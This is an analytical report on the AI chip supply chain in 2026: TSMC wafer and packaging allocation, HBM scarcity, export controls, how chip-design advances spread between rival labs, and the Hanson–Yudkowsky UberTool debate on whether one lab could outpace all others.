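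A customer pays nothing to make a forecast, so a foundry may also ask for a financial commitment. Under a typical long-term agreement, the customer reserves a number of wafers for several years and has to pay even if it doesn't take them all. Under a prepayment agreement, it pays part of the price before the foundry has installed the machines. Both arrangements move the risk of an idle factory from the foundry to the customer. By accepting either one, the customer also shows that it believes its own forecast.

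A customer with a good history can get factory capacity without prepaying, but an AI lab ordering its first chip has no such history. SemiAnalysis has described how TSMC built capacity for Apple without demanding prepayments, because it knew Apple's plans well and was sure that Apple would pay.

Price plays a limited role in rationing wafers because they account for a small share of an AI chip's price. TechNode (2026) reported that TSMC planned to raise N3 prices by up to 15 per cent in the second half of 2026. If a wafer costs $20,000 and yields 30 working chips of Jalapeño's size, each processor die costs about $670, and the full increase adds $100. Tripling the wafer price would add only about $1,300 per chip, and Nvidia's H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023.

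AI companies could pay much more than TSMC charges. Wei said in July that TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive that and it wants their trust. But when the price is lower than buyers would pay, they order more wafers than TSMC can make, and TSMC has to decide who gets them.

### Whether TSMC has favourites

Wei denies that this choice is unfair. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, he said that capacity was tight but "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". Three weeks earlier, the Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes had reported nearly the opposite in *TSMC prioritises AI, core clients; 3nm capacity remains constrained*. According to the summary of that report in Wccftech's *TSMC’s 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained* (2026), only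 long-standing, "loyal" customers were getting their chips.

Neither account is strong evidence. DigiTimes relied on unnamed chip design companies, some of which had probably received less than they wanted, and Wei has good reason to reassure waiting customers. Both accounts could still be right. If TSMC delivers what it planned with each customer years ago, it treats them all by the same rule, but those who planned early and on a large scale get most of the wafers. A company that arrives with a new design in 2026 finds those wafers already reserved.

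Apple's experience suggests that TSMC gives more weight to a customer's growth than to its loyalty. Apple was TSMC's largest customer for many years. According to Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told Apple's executives in August 2025 to expect the largest price rise in years, and Apple now has to compete for capacity it could once take for granted. At the time, Nvidia's annual sales were growing by 62 per cent and Apple's product sales by less than 4 per cent.

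Apple still gets a large share of capacity on newer processes that suit phones. It reportedly controls more than half of the early allocation of N2, TSMC's 2-nanometre family (Çıtak, 2026, *TSMC’s advanced chip capacity is booked out through 2028*).

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) calls TSMC a "kingmaker" and says it clearly puts AI companies ahead of consumer electronics. AI chips are large and expensive, they account for most of TSMC's growth, and the big AI labs have committed to buying computing years ahead. Relative newcomers can also gain priority. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, obtained more N3 capacity after taping out more AI chips, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). An AI lab could do the same, but it would first need finished designs and large commitments.

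### The shortage in late 2026

Until recently, AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding other industries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment.

That reserve is shrinking fast. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI accelerators and their supporting processors and network chips would use just under 60 per cent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. They calculated that moving a quarter of the phone makers' N3 wafers to AI in 2026 would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips, given enough memory and packaging. By 2027 there will be few phone wafers left to move. An AI company that wants more wafers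 will then have to take them from another AI company or wait for TSMC to expand.

TSMC was processing 160,000 to 175,000 N3 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode, and still could not meet demand. It is converting machines from its 5-nanometre lines and plans to start N3 production at two more factories in 2027, in Tainan and Arizona, and at another two in 2028. N2 brought in only 8 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but the company expects to more than double the N2 family's annual capacity in 2027.

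Demand is growing too. TSMC said in October that supply would be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, a Korean report on the call (박, 2026). The company had already taken into account its customers' finances and the power available to them.

Assessments of packaging supply have changed during the year. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought that the shortage of CoWoS packaging was easing, partly because TSMC had sized its packaging lines to match its limited wafer output. In July, Wei said that tight packaging supply was limiting his customers' growth, and in September Chen reported that packaging was still short. Both assessments may have been right at the time, because any extra wafers TSMC finds also need packaging.

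Nvidia takes about half of this packaging. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, cites a DigiTimes report that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026. Morgan Stanley's forecast, cited in 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, puts Nvidia's demand at 780,000 of 1.38 million wafers in 2026 (56 per cent) and 1.2 million of 2.68 million in 2027 (45 per cent). Nvidia would use 54 per cent more wafers in 2027 than in 2026, while all other companies' combined use would grow to almost two and a half times its 2026 level. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that AMD is one of the companies gaining.

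They may not all get what they want. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of 200,000 wafers a month. Even if TSMC made that many every month of the year, the total would be 2.4 million, about a tenth less than the demand Morgan Stanley expects.

Memory is at least as scarce. According to Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's share of all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from roughly 45 per cent at the start of 2024 to more than 75 per cent at the end of 2025. The three HBM manufacturers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reports that the shortage is likely to last through 2027.

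Memory makers can't easily increase the supply of HBM, because a given amount of it needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory, and the new HBM4 generation needs nearly four times as much. Chiam and colleagues add that ordinary memory has become so expensive that it can be as profitable as HBM. Memory makers therefore have little reason to switch more production to HBM unless AI companies pay more for it.

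| Component | Supply | Largest users |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 160,000–175,000 a month in mid-2026 | AI chips: just under 60 per cent in 2026, 86 per cent in 2027 (forecast) |
| N2 wafers | Capacity to more than double in 2027 | Apple: reportedly more than half of early output |
| CoWoS packaging | Reportedly at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 | Nvidia: 56 per cent of demand in 2026, 45 per cent in 2027 (forecast) |
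| HBM | Effectively sold out | Nvidia: more than 75 per cent in late 2025 |

### Why a better design does not bring more wafers

The computing power that a lab adds in a year is:

new computing = wafers × working chips per wafer × performance per chip

Suppose a rival gets 100,000 wafers and a lab gets 10,000, and each wafer yields 30 working chips. The rival adds three million chips and the lab 300,000. If the lab's chip is 1.5 times as good, its 300,000 chips are equivalent to 450,000 of the rival's, or 15 per cent of the rival's new computing. A six-month software lead, which multiplies the lab's effective compute by about 1.7, raises that figure to 26 per cent. Without the software lead, the lab's chip would have to be ten times as good as the rival's to match the rival's new computing.

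A better chip gives TSMC no direct reason to sell the lab more wafers, since TSMC charges the same for a wafer of excellent chips as for a wafer of mediocre ones. A better chip can help indirectly by earning the lab money for a larger order, but TSMC then adds that order to its plans for later years.

The roughly eight million Jalapeños in OpenAI's 10-gigawatt plan would need about 270,000 wafers for their processor dies, assuming 30 working chips per wafer. That is less than two months of TSMC's current N3 output, so the factories could make the dies quickly if other customers had not reserved the wafers.

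A better design can, however, make better use of whichever component is scarcest. A lab with enough wafers for a million chips, packaging for 800,000 and memory for 600,000 can complete only 600,000 chips. If its engineers redesign the chip and the models so that each unit of work needs a third less HBM, the same memory supports 50 per cent more computing, as long as the wafers and packaging are available. AI designers could be very useful for this, because they can rework a chip around a shortage. But the gain only multiplies what the lab has been allocated, so a rival with ten times as much memory would still be well ahead.

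### What would stop a rich lab from buying the queue

If AI companies were willing to pay several times the current price for chips, a lab with a large software lead and plenty of revenue might offer to buy most of TSMC's output. Its rivals would then fall behind for lack of chips, regardless of how good the lab's own chip design was.

TSMC would have strong commercial reasons to refuse to sell most of its output to one lab. It bears most of the risk when demand falls, because it owns the factories. Culpium calculates that TSMC spent more than 33 per cent of its 2024 revenue on plants and equipment, while Nvidia spent 2.5 per cent. If one lab took most of the output and then failed, or moved to another foundry, TSMC would still have to pay for the machines. And if that lab had driven its rivals out of business, TSMC would have to negotiate with a single large buyer.

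When an analyst asked in July about the growing share of TSMC's largest customers, Wei said it didn't concern him, partly because so many new companies were entering AI. This suggests he would worry more if fewer were entering. But although TSMC wants several customers, it doesn't treat them equally. It already lets Nvidia take half of its advanced packaging, and a lab with a big enough order might reach a similar position over a few years.

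Existing commitments are a firmer obstacle in the short run. TechInsights' *Utilization in High-Value Nodes Spikes* (2026) reported in February that customers had booked all N3 capacity through 2027, and Çıtak wrote in March that advanced capacity was booked through 2028. Chiam and colleagues say that for the next two years, a company can get a larger allocation only if others give up part of theirs. TSMC could break its promises to those other customers for a high enough price, but it would lose the trust customers need to plan their products around its factories for five years or more.

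The lab could instead pay the other customers to give up their wafers. A phone maker with weak sales might agree, since an N3 wafer is worth more to an AI lab. A rival AI company would be much less willing, because it needs the chips to compete.

American antitrust law might not stop a lab from outbidding its rivals for wafers. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a small sawmill accused a much larger competitor of overpaying for logs to deprive it of wood. The US Supreme Court ruled that high bids are not illegal in themselves. The sawmill had to show that its competitor paid so much for logs that it sold its own products at a loss, and that it was likely to recover the loss later. A lab that earned a profit on every wafer would probably be safe under that test, even if its rivals suffered badly.

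A contract that barred TSMC from supplying a rival would be riskier, because courts are stricter about deals that shut competitors out of a market. Either kind of case could take years, though, and by then a six-month software lead would be long over.

Governments can act faster. When car makers ran out of chips in early 2021, the governments of Germany, Japan and the United States asked Taiwan for help, and TSMC said it would prioritise car chips where it could. Governments that feared the power of one AI lab could ask TSMC to keep supplying the others. But a government might instead favour the leader if it thought one very strong national company was its best chance against a foreign rival. So government influence over the foundries makes an escape less likely only if officials want to prevent one.

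Together, these obstacles make it unlikely that one lab will suddenly buy the whole queue. They do less to stop a lab that gradually increases its share by making larger commitments each year, as Nvidia did.

### Ways round the queue

The most common way to get chips sooner is to buy them from a company that already has a large allocation, as OpenAI does with Nvidia's Rubin. Chiam and colleagues report that Anthropic's demand is one reason for the rapid growth in production of Google's TPUs. A lab that buys this way pays the seller's profit margin and runs the same chips as its competitors. Even an in-house chip can depend on another company's allocation. Broadcom, OpenAI's partner on Jalapeño, has one of the largest reservations of TSMC's packaging capacity after Nvidia's.

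Samsung is the main alternative to TSMC for wafers. Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung in 2025, and Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won work on Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which TSMC will also make. Samsung has also entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Anthropic has reportedly held talks with Samsung, though these don't reserve any capacity. In March 2026, Wccftech reported few signs that interest in Samsung and Intel was turning into large orders, and suggested that customers who leave TSMC may damage their relations with it.

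Moving a chip to another foundry takes a lot of work. The circuit description can stay mostly the same, but Samsung's transistors and wires differ from TSMC's in size, speed and power use, so engineers have to redo the physical layout and recheck the timing. They also need new masks and versions of all the licensed blocks that work on Samsung's process. The result may be slower or use more power than the original. Wei put the whole process, from test chips to volume production, at about five years.

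AI could shorten the layout and timing work. A lab whose agents could move a design to another factory in weeks could more easily use any spare capacity that appeared. This may be one of the better uses of a software lead in chip design. But it would not improve Samsung's yields or give Samsung more machines, and rivals could also send their designs there.

Intel has made more progress in packaging than in manufacturing AI processors for others. Its EMIB technology connects dies through small silicon bridges, and Chiam and colleagues report that Amazon and Google are adopting it to different degrees for their Trainium chips and TPUs. Wei welcomes this, because a customer that packages chips at Intel can still buy the wafers from TSMC. Packaging companies such as Amkor and ASE also take on some of the work. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor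 supply chain* that the shortage had pushed orders to other foundries and packaging companies by July. These alternatives help a lab that has wafers but no packaging, but most of those wafers still come from TSMC.

Offering more money may do more to secure supply in the memory market, where manufacturers have raised prices much more freely than TSMC. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 per cent gross margin. Customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the ASML machines in them, according to Epoch AI.

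OpenAI made the most ambitious attempt to secure memory in October 2025, when it signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix with a target of 900,000 wafers a month. By some estimates, that was about 40 per cent of the world's DRAM production at the time. Letters of intent usually don't oblige anyone to buy or deliver, so the target is weak evidence of how much memory OpenAI will receive. If a lab did secure that much, it could hurt its rivals even if it lacked the processors to use it all, because they would have to get HBM for their own AI chips from a smaller remaining supply.

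A lab's most drastic option is to own its factory. Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, announced a plan to build one in Texas called Terafab. In April 2026, Wei responded that there are no shortcuts, since a new factory takes three to five years to reach full production.

By October, TSMC was in talks about the project. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* reports that Wei insisted that TSMC run any factory it took part in. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that he said the two sides were still discussing how to cooperate, and that TSMC was also considering Texas for a factory of its own.

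If the talks succeed, Musk's companies might get first claim on the output in return for paying for the building, which would give them an advantage over labs that have to share. But TSMC would keep the manufacturing knowledge and could use what its engineers learned there for other customers. If the talks fail, Musk's companies will have to develop an advanced process themselves or license one from another manufacturer.

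A lab that owns a factory no longer has to share TSMC's wafers, but it still has to compete with TSMC for chipmaking machines. A leading-edge factory needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers also want. TSMC said in October that chipmaking equipment was still in short supply.

### Labs outside the shared pool

Chinese labs can't order advanced AI chips from TSMC on the same terms as other labs. The United States has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and the rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology. The rules apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan because those factories depend on American equipment.

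Enforcement of American export controls has had gaps. In 2024, researchers found a die made by TSMC in an AI processor from Huawei, which had been under stricter controls since 2020. TSMC had made such dies for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which it then stopped supplying. American rules introduced in January 2025 required foundries to presume that large chips made on advanced processes are restricted AI chips unless a trusted designer or packaging company shows otherwise. This makes it harder for a lab to obtain wafers by ordering through a little-known company.

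The controls also cover memory. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI, before new American rules effectively closed that market. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon increased their purchases at the same time, and by the second half of 2025 they were using nearly all of the world's HBM. The rules therefore left more memory for the companies still able to buy it, although their own demand soon absorbed it.

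Chinese labs can still rent computing in data centres abroad where the rules allow, and the American government has sometimes licensed sales of finished chips to China. According to Chiam and colleagues, Nvidia had Amkor package H200 chips for China when it expected licences. But a licensed sale gives a Chinese lab a chip that someone else designed, and the American government can stop such sales. To make its own advanced design, a Chinese lab has to rely mainly on domestic foundries such as SMIC. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints its finest patterns in several passes with older ones, which raises costs and lowers yields.

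The shared foundry therefore limits differences only among the labs that may use it. As an invented example, suppose a Chinese lab gets a fifth as many chips as an American lab, and each chip is half as good. The Chinese lab would need software ten times as efficient to match the American lab's effective compute, which would take about two years if software efficiency triples every year. With the same software, the American lab would be about two years ahead even without a better chip design.

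The separation also protects Chinese labs in one respect. An American lab that bought all of TSMC's spare wafers would leave its domestic rivals short, but it could not buy up SMIC's output. To get ahead of every rival, it would also have to outpace Chinese labs, whose chip supply is worse than its own but doesn't depend on TSMC.

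## How chip improvements reach rival labs

Labs that share a foundry also share many of their suppliers' improvements. An improvement that a lab makes in private gives it an advantage over its rivals only until they have it too, a delay called the diffusion time. Rivals can buy some improvements as finished products. Other improvements reach rivals only as knowledge, and the rivals must then design and manufacture a chip themselves. OpenAI needed about 16 months to design its Jalapeño chip, and volume production will come about 25 months after that.

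The times in this table are rough estimates, and most rest on one or two cases.

| Channel | What rivals get | What they don't get | Diffusion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant chips | A finished chip | Control over its design | Up to about six months |
| In-house chips that the owner rents out or sells | Computing on the chip | The design, and the owner's low costs | Several months to three years |
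| Foundry processes | Better transistors and higher yields | Other customers' layouts | Close to zero for customers with capacity |
| Design software | Faster tools and AI features | Other customers' code and private agents | One to two years |
| Design partners | Reusable circuits and general experience | Other customers' architectures | One to three years, until the next project |
| Engineers who change employer | Judgement about what works | Files, code and simulators | Weeks for the knowledge, then two to three and a half years for a chip |
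| Talks, patents and teardowns | The main ideas | Most details, and the software | 9 to 18 months for the knowledge, then the same wait for a chip |

### Chips that rivals can buy or rent

Merchant chips spread improvements fastest. Nvidia began shipping Rubin in August 2026, and OpenAI planned to deploy it at scale in the same quarter. Any rival with an order in place could do the same, so a lab's place in the queue mattered more than what it knew. If a lab's models helped Nvidia design a better GPU, its rivals could buy that GPU too.

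According to *阿莫迪，你比张无忌还厉害* (苗, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the labs' chip plans, Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to work with Nvidia to make its Claude models run well on future GPUs, and Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If Nvidia improves its chips as a result, OpenAI can buy them too, and Anthropic keeps only the kernels and other software it writes for Claude.

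A lab that designs its own chip still depends on this shared market. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that Jalapeño isn't designed for training, which leaves OpenAI highly dependent on Nvidia and other suppliers. Jalapeño could still help with reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce many attempts to learn from, and producing them is inference.

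Google's TPUs are the main example of an in-house chip that reaches competitors. Google began using the first TPU in 2015 and opened a later version to cloud customers in 2018. The wait is now much shorter. Google announced its seventh-generation TPU in April 2025 and made it generally available that November. Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's Gemini, said in October 2025 that it would use up to a million TPUs. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to take several gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity, starting in 2027.

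Anthropic gets the TPU's performance this way, but 苗 notes that Google chooses the architecture, manufacturing process and foundry. Google can also serve its own researchers first when chips are scarce. It avoids the profit margin that an outside customer pays, so the same chip may cost Google less than Anthropic.

Anthropic has more influence at Amazon. Its engineers talk to Amazon's chip designers almost daily, about everything from kernels to the architecture of the next Trainium chip. By the end of 2025, Claude was running on more than a million Trainium2 chips. But Amazon owns the designs and can sell the improved chips to anyone.

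Google has several reasons to supply a competitor. It earns money on each chip, spreads the cost of the design over more of them, and has owned part of Anthropic since 2023. OpenAI has so far kept its Jalapeño chip for its own use. Its hardware chief, Richard Ho, told Axios that OpenAI needs Jalapeño so much that he can't imagine when it could sell any. *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use* (Roach, 2026) reports that the company has not ruled out a broader rollout but expects to be very busy for a long time.

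A lab that buys or rents an unfamiliar chip needs software that runs its models well on it. This requirement used to greatly slow the spread of better chips to rival labs, but AI can now write many of the kernels (the low-level code that runs on the chip). Chip companies are also paying for software that works on many processors. In June 2026, Qualcomm agreed to buy Modular, which makes such software, for about $3.9 billion (Nusca, 2026, *OpenAI and Broadcom's AI chip has a name*). As models become easier to move between chips, labs can switch sooner to whichever chip is best.

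### Factories, design software and design partners

A foundry passes on improvements through its process design kit, a set of files that describes how the transistors behave and how wide and far apart the wires must be. Chip designers sign a confidentiality agreement to get these files, which they then use in their design software. When TSMC improves a process, it updates the kit, and every customer on that process can use the new version.

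Apple was selling phones with chips made on the N3 process by September 2023, while the main AI chips moved to N3 in 2026. AI processors are much larger than phone chips, so defects ruin a larger share of them, and their designers often wait until the factory has brought the defect rate down. The delay did not come from Apple keeping the process secret. The Rubin and Jalapeño packages, from different AI companies, taped out only one month apart.

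Apple's early orders helped later customers because TSMC's engineers learned to reduce defects while making Apple's chips. Similarly, if an AI lab helped TSMC find the cause of a defect, both the lab and its rivals would get more working chips from their wafers. TSMC sometimes adapts a process for one large customer, as it did with the version Nvidia calls 4N, but an AI lab with small orders can't expect that. Even Nvidia's version belonged to a process family that others used.

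Design software spreads improvements in a similar way. Costa reported in 2025 that TSMC, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens were moving parts of their work to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Synopsys expected its PrimeSim circuit simulator to run 30 times faster on them. Cadence built a computer for chip design, the Millennium M2000, around Blackwell. Any company that licenses these tools can use the faster versions to design a chip that competes with Nvidia's. The chip design loop is therefore already running across the industry, and no single company keeps its benefits to itself.

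AI methods have also reached commercial chip-design tools quickly. Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie started the work that became AlphaChip at Google in 2018. Synopsys launched DSO.ai, which also uses reinforcement learning, in 2020, and Cadence followed with Cerebrus in 2021. These products mostly choose settings for the design software, whereas AlphaChip places memory blocks. But Google's rivals could soon buy tools based on the same general idea.

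Companies are also selling the current AI agents. Cadence sells ChipStack, and Siemens has added agents to its Questa One verification software. Wang warns that the vendors measured their speedups on different tasks, so they can't be compared directly. The start-up ChipAgents sells subscriptions to agents that run Synopsys and Cadence simulators and learn from the results, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

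Engineers take time to adopt a new tool. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview with Goldie and Mirhoseini, Goldie recalls showing results to Google's TPU engineers every week for about two years. Each engineer was responsible for a block and would take the blame if a strange-looking AI layout failed. They also rejected the wire-length measure that academics used and helped write better ones. If a team in the same company needed two years of persuasion, a rival that buys a similar tool may also need time to trust it, although AlphaChip's success has probably made that easier.

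Design partners carry practical experience from one lab to another. Nusca writes that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all work with companies such as Broadcom and Marvell. Broadcom has worked on Google's TPUs since 2016, and it now also does the physical design of OpenAI's chips. It uses its own high-speed connection circuits in each project, along with what its engineers have learned about packaging, testing and production. If Broadcom improves one of those circuits while working for OpenAI, it can usually offer the improved version to Google for the next TPU, though it can't share OpenAI's architecture.

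### How suppliers keep designs apart

Contracts with a design partner usually distinguish what the partner brought to the project from what the customer created. The partner can reuse its own circuits elsewhere but must keep the customer's architecture and code confidential. It can assign separate teams to competing customers and give each team access only to its own customer's files.

A lab can also reveal less to Broadcom by converting its readable RTL code into a netlist, a list of millions of gates and the connections between them, before sending it. Someone could work backwards from the netlist to the original design, but it would take a lot of effort. The foundry still needs the complete layout to make the masks.

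Suppliers also have strong commercial reasons to keep customers' secrets. TSMC sells no chips of its own, so it gains little from a customer's design. If customers stopped trusting it, it would lose business worth far more than a stolen layout. Broadcom sells its own networking chips, but its custom-chip business also depends on customers who compete with one another.

A stolen layout would also be of limited help to a rival. Even if the rival got a copy on the day of tape-out and sent it straight to the factory, it would wait 12 to 25 months for volume production and would still lack the kernels, compiler and racks that make the chip useful. By then the leader would be working on the next design, or the one after that. Buying a TPU is faster and legal, and the software comes with it.

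Confidentiality can't prevent every kind of learning. A Broadcom engineer who has solved a timing problem for one customer will recognise it in the next project and know that it can be solved. Customers pay Broadcom partly for this experience.

### Engineers, talks and teardowns

Engineers take much more with them when they move to a rival lab. Clive Chan, who described himself as the second hardware employee in OpenAI's chip programme, announced on June 6, 2026 that he had left OpenAI, according to Pulse 2.0's *Clive Chan joins Anthropic after helping build custom AI chip program*. He had already started at Anthropic.

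Chan's new role at Anthropic wasn't clear, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic poaches OpenAI's second-ever chip engineer as both companies race toward IPOs*. He described it as "perplexity per picojoule", which means getting better predictions from a language model for each unit of energy. That could involve new chips or better software on existing ones. 苗 says Anthropic hired him to lead its chip project, which goes further than Chan's own description.

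Two months later, on August 5, Anthropic confirmed that it was building a chip team. It was looking for engineers who had "shipped silicon", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026) reports that later that month it hired Amir Salek, who had run Google's TPU business until 2022 and delivered the first seven generations of TPUs.

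OpenAI had built its own team in much the same way. Ho had helped lead the TPU project during almost nine years at Google, then worked for a year at the chip company Lightmatter, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI appoints former Google TPU leader as head of hardware*. Chan came from Tesla, where he had worked on a chip for training neural networks. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore both drawn on Google's experience, and Anthropic has now also gained some of OpenAI's.

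California, where these companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid employees from working for a competitor. Trade secret law still bars departing employees from taking files or using confidential details. They can legally use general skills, such as knowing which parts of a project usually run late or how many engineers a task needs. This can save a new team from expensive mistakes, but the team still has to write its own code.

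Chan joined OpenAI in January 2024, some months before SemiAnalysis says the first people were hired to work on Jalapeño. Counted from his arrival, the chip took 22 months to tape out instead of 16. If Anthropic started in August 2026 and took 16 months to tape out and 25 more to reach volume, it would have large numbers of chips in January 2030. With a nine-month design phase and a production ramp as fast as Rubin's, it could have them in May 2028. Hiring moved the knowledge within weeks, but Anthropic will take years to turn it into a large fleet of its own chips.

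Conference talks give rivals less information, but they reach all of them at once. OpenAI presented Jalapeño at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, nine months after tape-out and before it had deployed any of the chips. ServeTheHome reports that the slides covered the project's timeline and the two quantities the designers cared about most (the time until a user receives the last token of an answer, and tokens per joule). A rival's architects could learn from the talk what OpenAI considered worth optimising and how it arranged memory and cores.

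Companies give talks about their chips to attract engineers and customers, and they choose what to leave out. Patents have to be more precise, but applications are normally published 18 months after filing, and rivals may not copy the invention once the patent is granted. In a teardown, specialists open a chip, remove one layer at a time and photograph the circuits. American law allows this for analysis. A teardown reveals the size of each memory and the number of cores, and sometimes how a circuit works, but little about the software.

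OpenAI doesn't sell Jalapeño, which makes a teardown difficult. TechInsights, which is well known for teardowns, instead based its analysis of the chip on what OpenAI disclosed at Hot Chips. A company that keeps its chips inside its own data centres can probably hide the details for years, whereas anyone can buy an Nvidia GPU and take it apart.

### What stays private

A lab that designs its own chip can fit it to models no one else has seen. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) gives the example of an accelerator with slightly more or less memory than a model needs. Suppose a merchant chip has 20 per cent more memory than the lab can use, and memory makes up a third of its cost. A chip with the right amount would cost about 6 per cent less. The lab could find several such savings, and rivals with different models would benefit less from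 copying them.

Sources disagree about how much this fit matters for Jalapeño. Semafor presents it as an example of a chip that works particularly well with one company's models. SemiAnalysis says this common view is wrong and that OpenAI made a general chip for AI inference. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño's advantage grew on its own frontier models, but gives no figures. But the chip also did very well on three models that weren't part of its original plan, so most of its advantage probably doesn't depend on a close fit, and a rival could use many of the same ideas.

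The kernels are also private, but useful only on the chip they were written for, and OpenAI says that each new family of models needs new kernels. The ability to write kernels quickly therefore matters more than any particular kernel. That ability is partly for sale, because OpenAI's engineers used its Codex agent, which outside programmers can also use.

The same applies to design agents. OpenAI said in June 2026 that the models it serves to users were helping to improve its infrastructure, and a chip engineer at Google or Nvidia can buy access to those models. An unreleased model gives OpenAI an advantage only until OpenAI releases it or a rival catches up. Outsiders can't buy the material the lab uses with the model, such as the tests, the records of earlier designs and a simulator whose predictions the lab has checked against its own chip.

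This material could become more valuable with each generation. Goldie told Sequoia Capital that the advantage of AlphaChip's layouts over others grew as it trained on more TPU blocks. A company that has designed five chips would then have better design agents than a company that has designed one, even if both used the same language model. But Goldie also expects that synthetic designs, generated for training, can supply far more data than any customer could. If she is right, a newcomer won't need Google's archive.

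### Could a lab improve its tools in secret and outrun everyone?

The economist Robin Hanson raised this question in November 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool. His post *Fund UberTool?* opens the book of his debate with Yudkowsky about whether one AI project could overtake the world. Hanson notes that some tools help people improve other tools. If tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A, all three can improve together. When the cycle is short and the help is strong, they may improve very quickly.

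UberTool believes it has found such a set of tools. It keeps nearly all its improvements secret and uses each one to make the next. It plans to start selling products only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

He doubted it because bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. In his view, only three in history changed the world's growth rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. A small closed company also gives up outside help. Other firms would keep improving thousands of tools that UberTool needed, but UberTool's team would have to do all the work on its secret ones.

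Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer in California. As Hanson recalls in *Friendly Teams*, Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better tools, including better computer tools. He led a skilled team that worked on this, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, videoconferencing and other inventions. Hanson suggested that if the UberTool plan could work for anyone, it should have worked for Engelbart. But several of his engineers moved to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and other companies made most of the money.

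Yudkowsky replied in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* (2008) that the feedback in Engelbart's project was too weak. The tools helped his engineers with part of their work but didn't improve the brains that did the hard thinking. If the tools had made a fifth of the work instantaneous, the team would have been only 1.25 times as fast, and a better mouse could have added almost nothing. An AI that improves its own thinking would not have this limit. Yudkowsky therefore thought Engelbart's failure was poor evidence about AI.

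The chip industry now gives each of them some support. Yudkowsky's objection has become stronger because AI agents do much of the thinking in a chip project, including writing code and finding faults, which brings them much closer to replacing the engineer than the mouse ever was. But better models barely speed up the physical steps after tape-out, so those steps still limit progress, as human brains did for Engelbart.

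Hanson's doubts about a closed company apply well to chips. A lab may own the model, the architecture and the data centre, but it still depends on simulators from Synopsys, a factory in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Those suppliers all learn from its orders and serve its rivals. To bring the whole cycle in-house, the lab would have to replace them while the rest of the industry kept improving. A lab can do software research almost entirely in-house, so its software work resembles UberTool much more than its chip work does.

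UberTool also has no obvious way to pay its bills. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to 苗, and it will have to pay for far more chips in the coming years. A commenter in a later LessWrong discussion, *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, suggested that UberTool would fail because it put too much into productivity and too little into growth, but that an AI might do both at once. Today's labs try to do both by selling access to their models, using the money to buy computing, and keeping their newest models and some of their chips to themselves for a while.

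### Selling the design tools or keeping them

A lab with excellent AI for chip design could sell it to other chip companies. The existing market for chip-design software is fairly small. Synopsys and Cadence had a combined revenue of about $12 billion in 2025, while Nvidia earned nine times as much from data centres in a single quarter of 2026. AI that replaced engineers could earn more than today's software, because customers would pay for it out of their salary budgets.

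In a hypothetical example, a lab spends $50 billion a year on computing, including $10 billion on in-house chips, and its private tools make those chips 20 per cent better. That $10 billion then buys as much computing as $12 billion would without the tools. If the lab sold the tools, its own chips would be just as good, but rivals who bought the tools would have lower costs too, and competition might force the lab to pass its $2 billion saving on to customers. To make up for that, it would have to earn $2 billion a year from selling the tools, a sixth of Synopsys's and Cadence's combined revenue.

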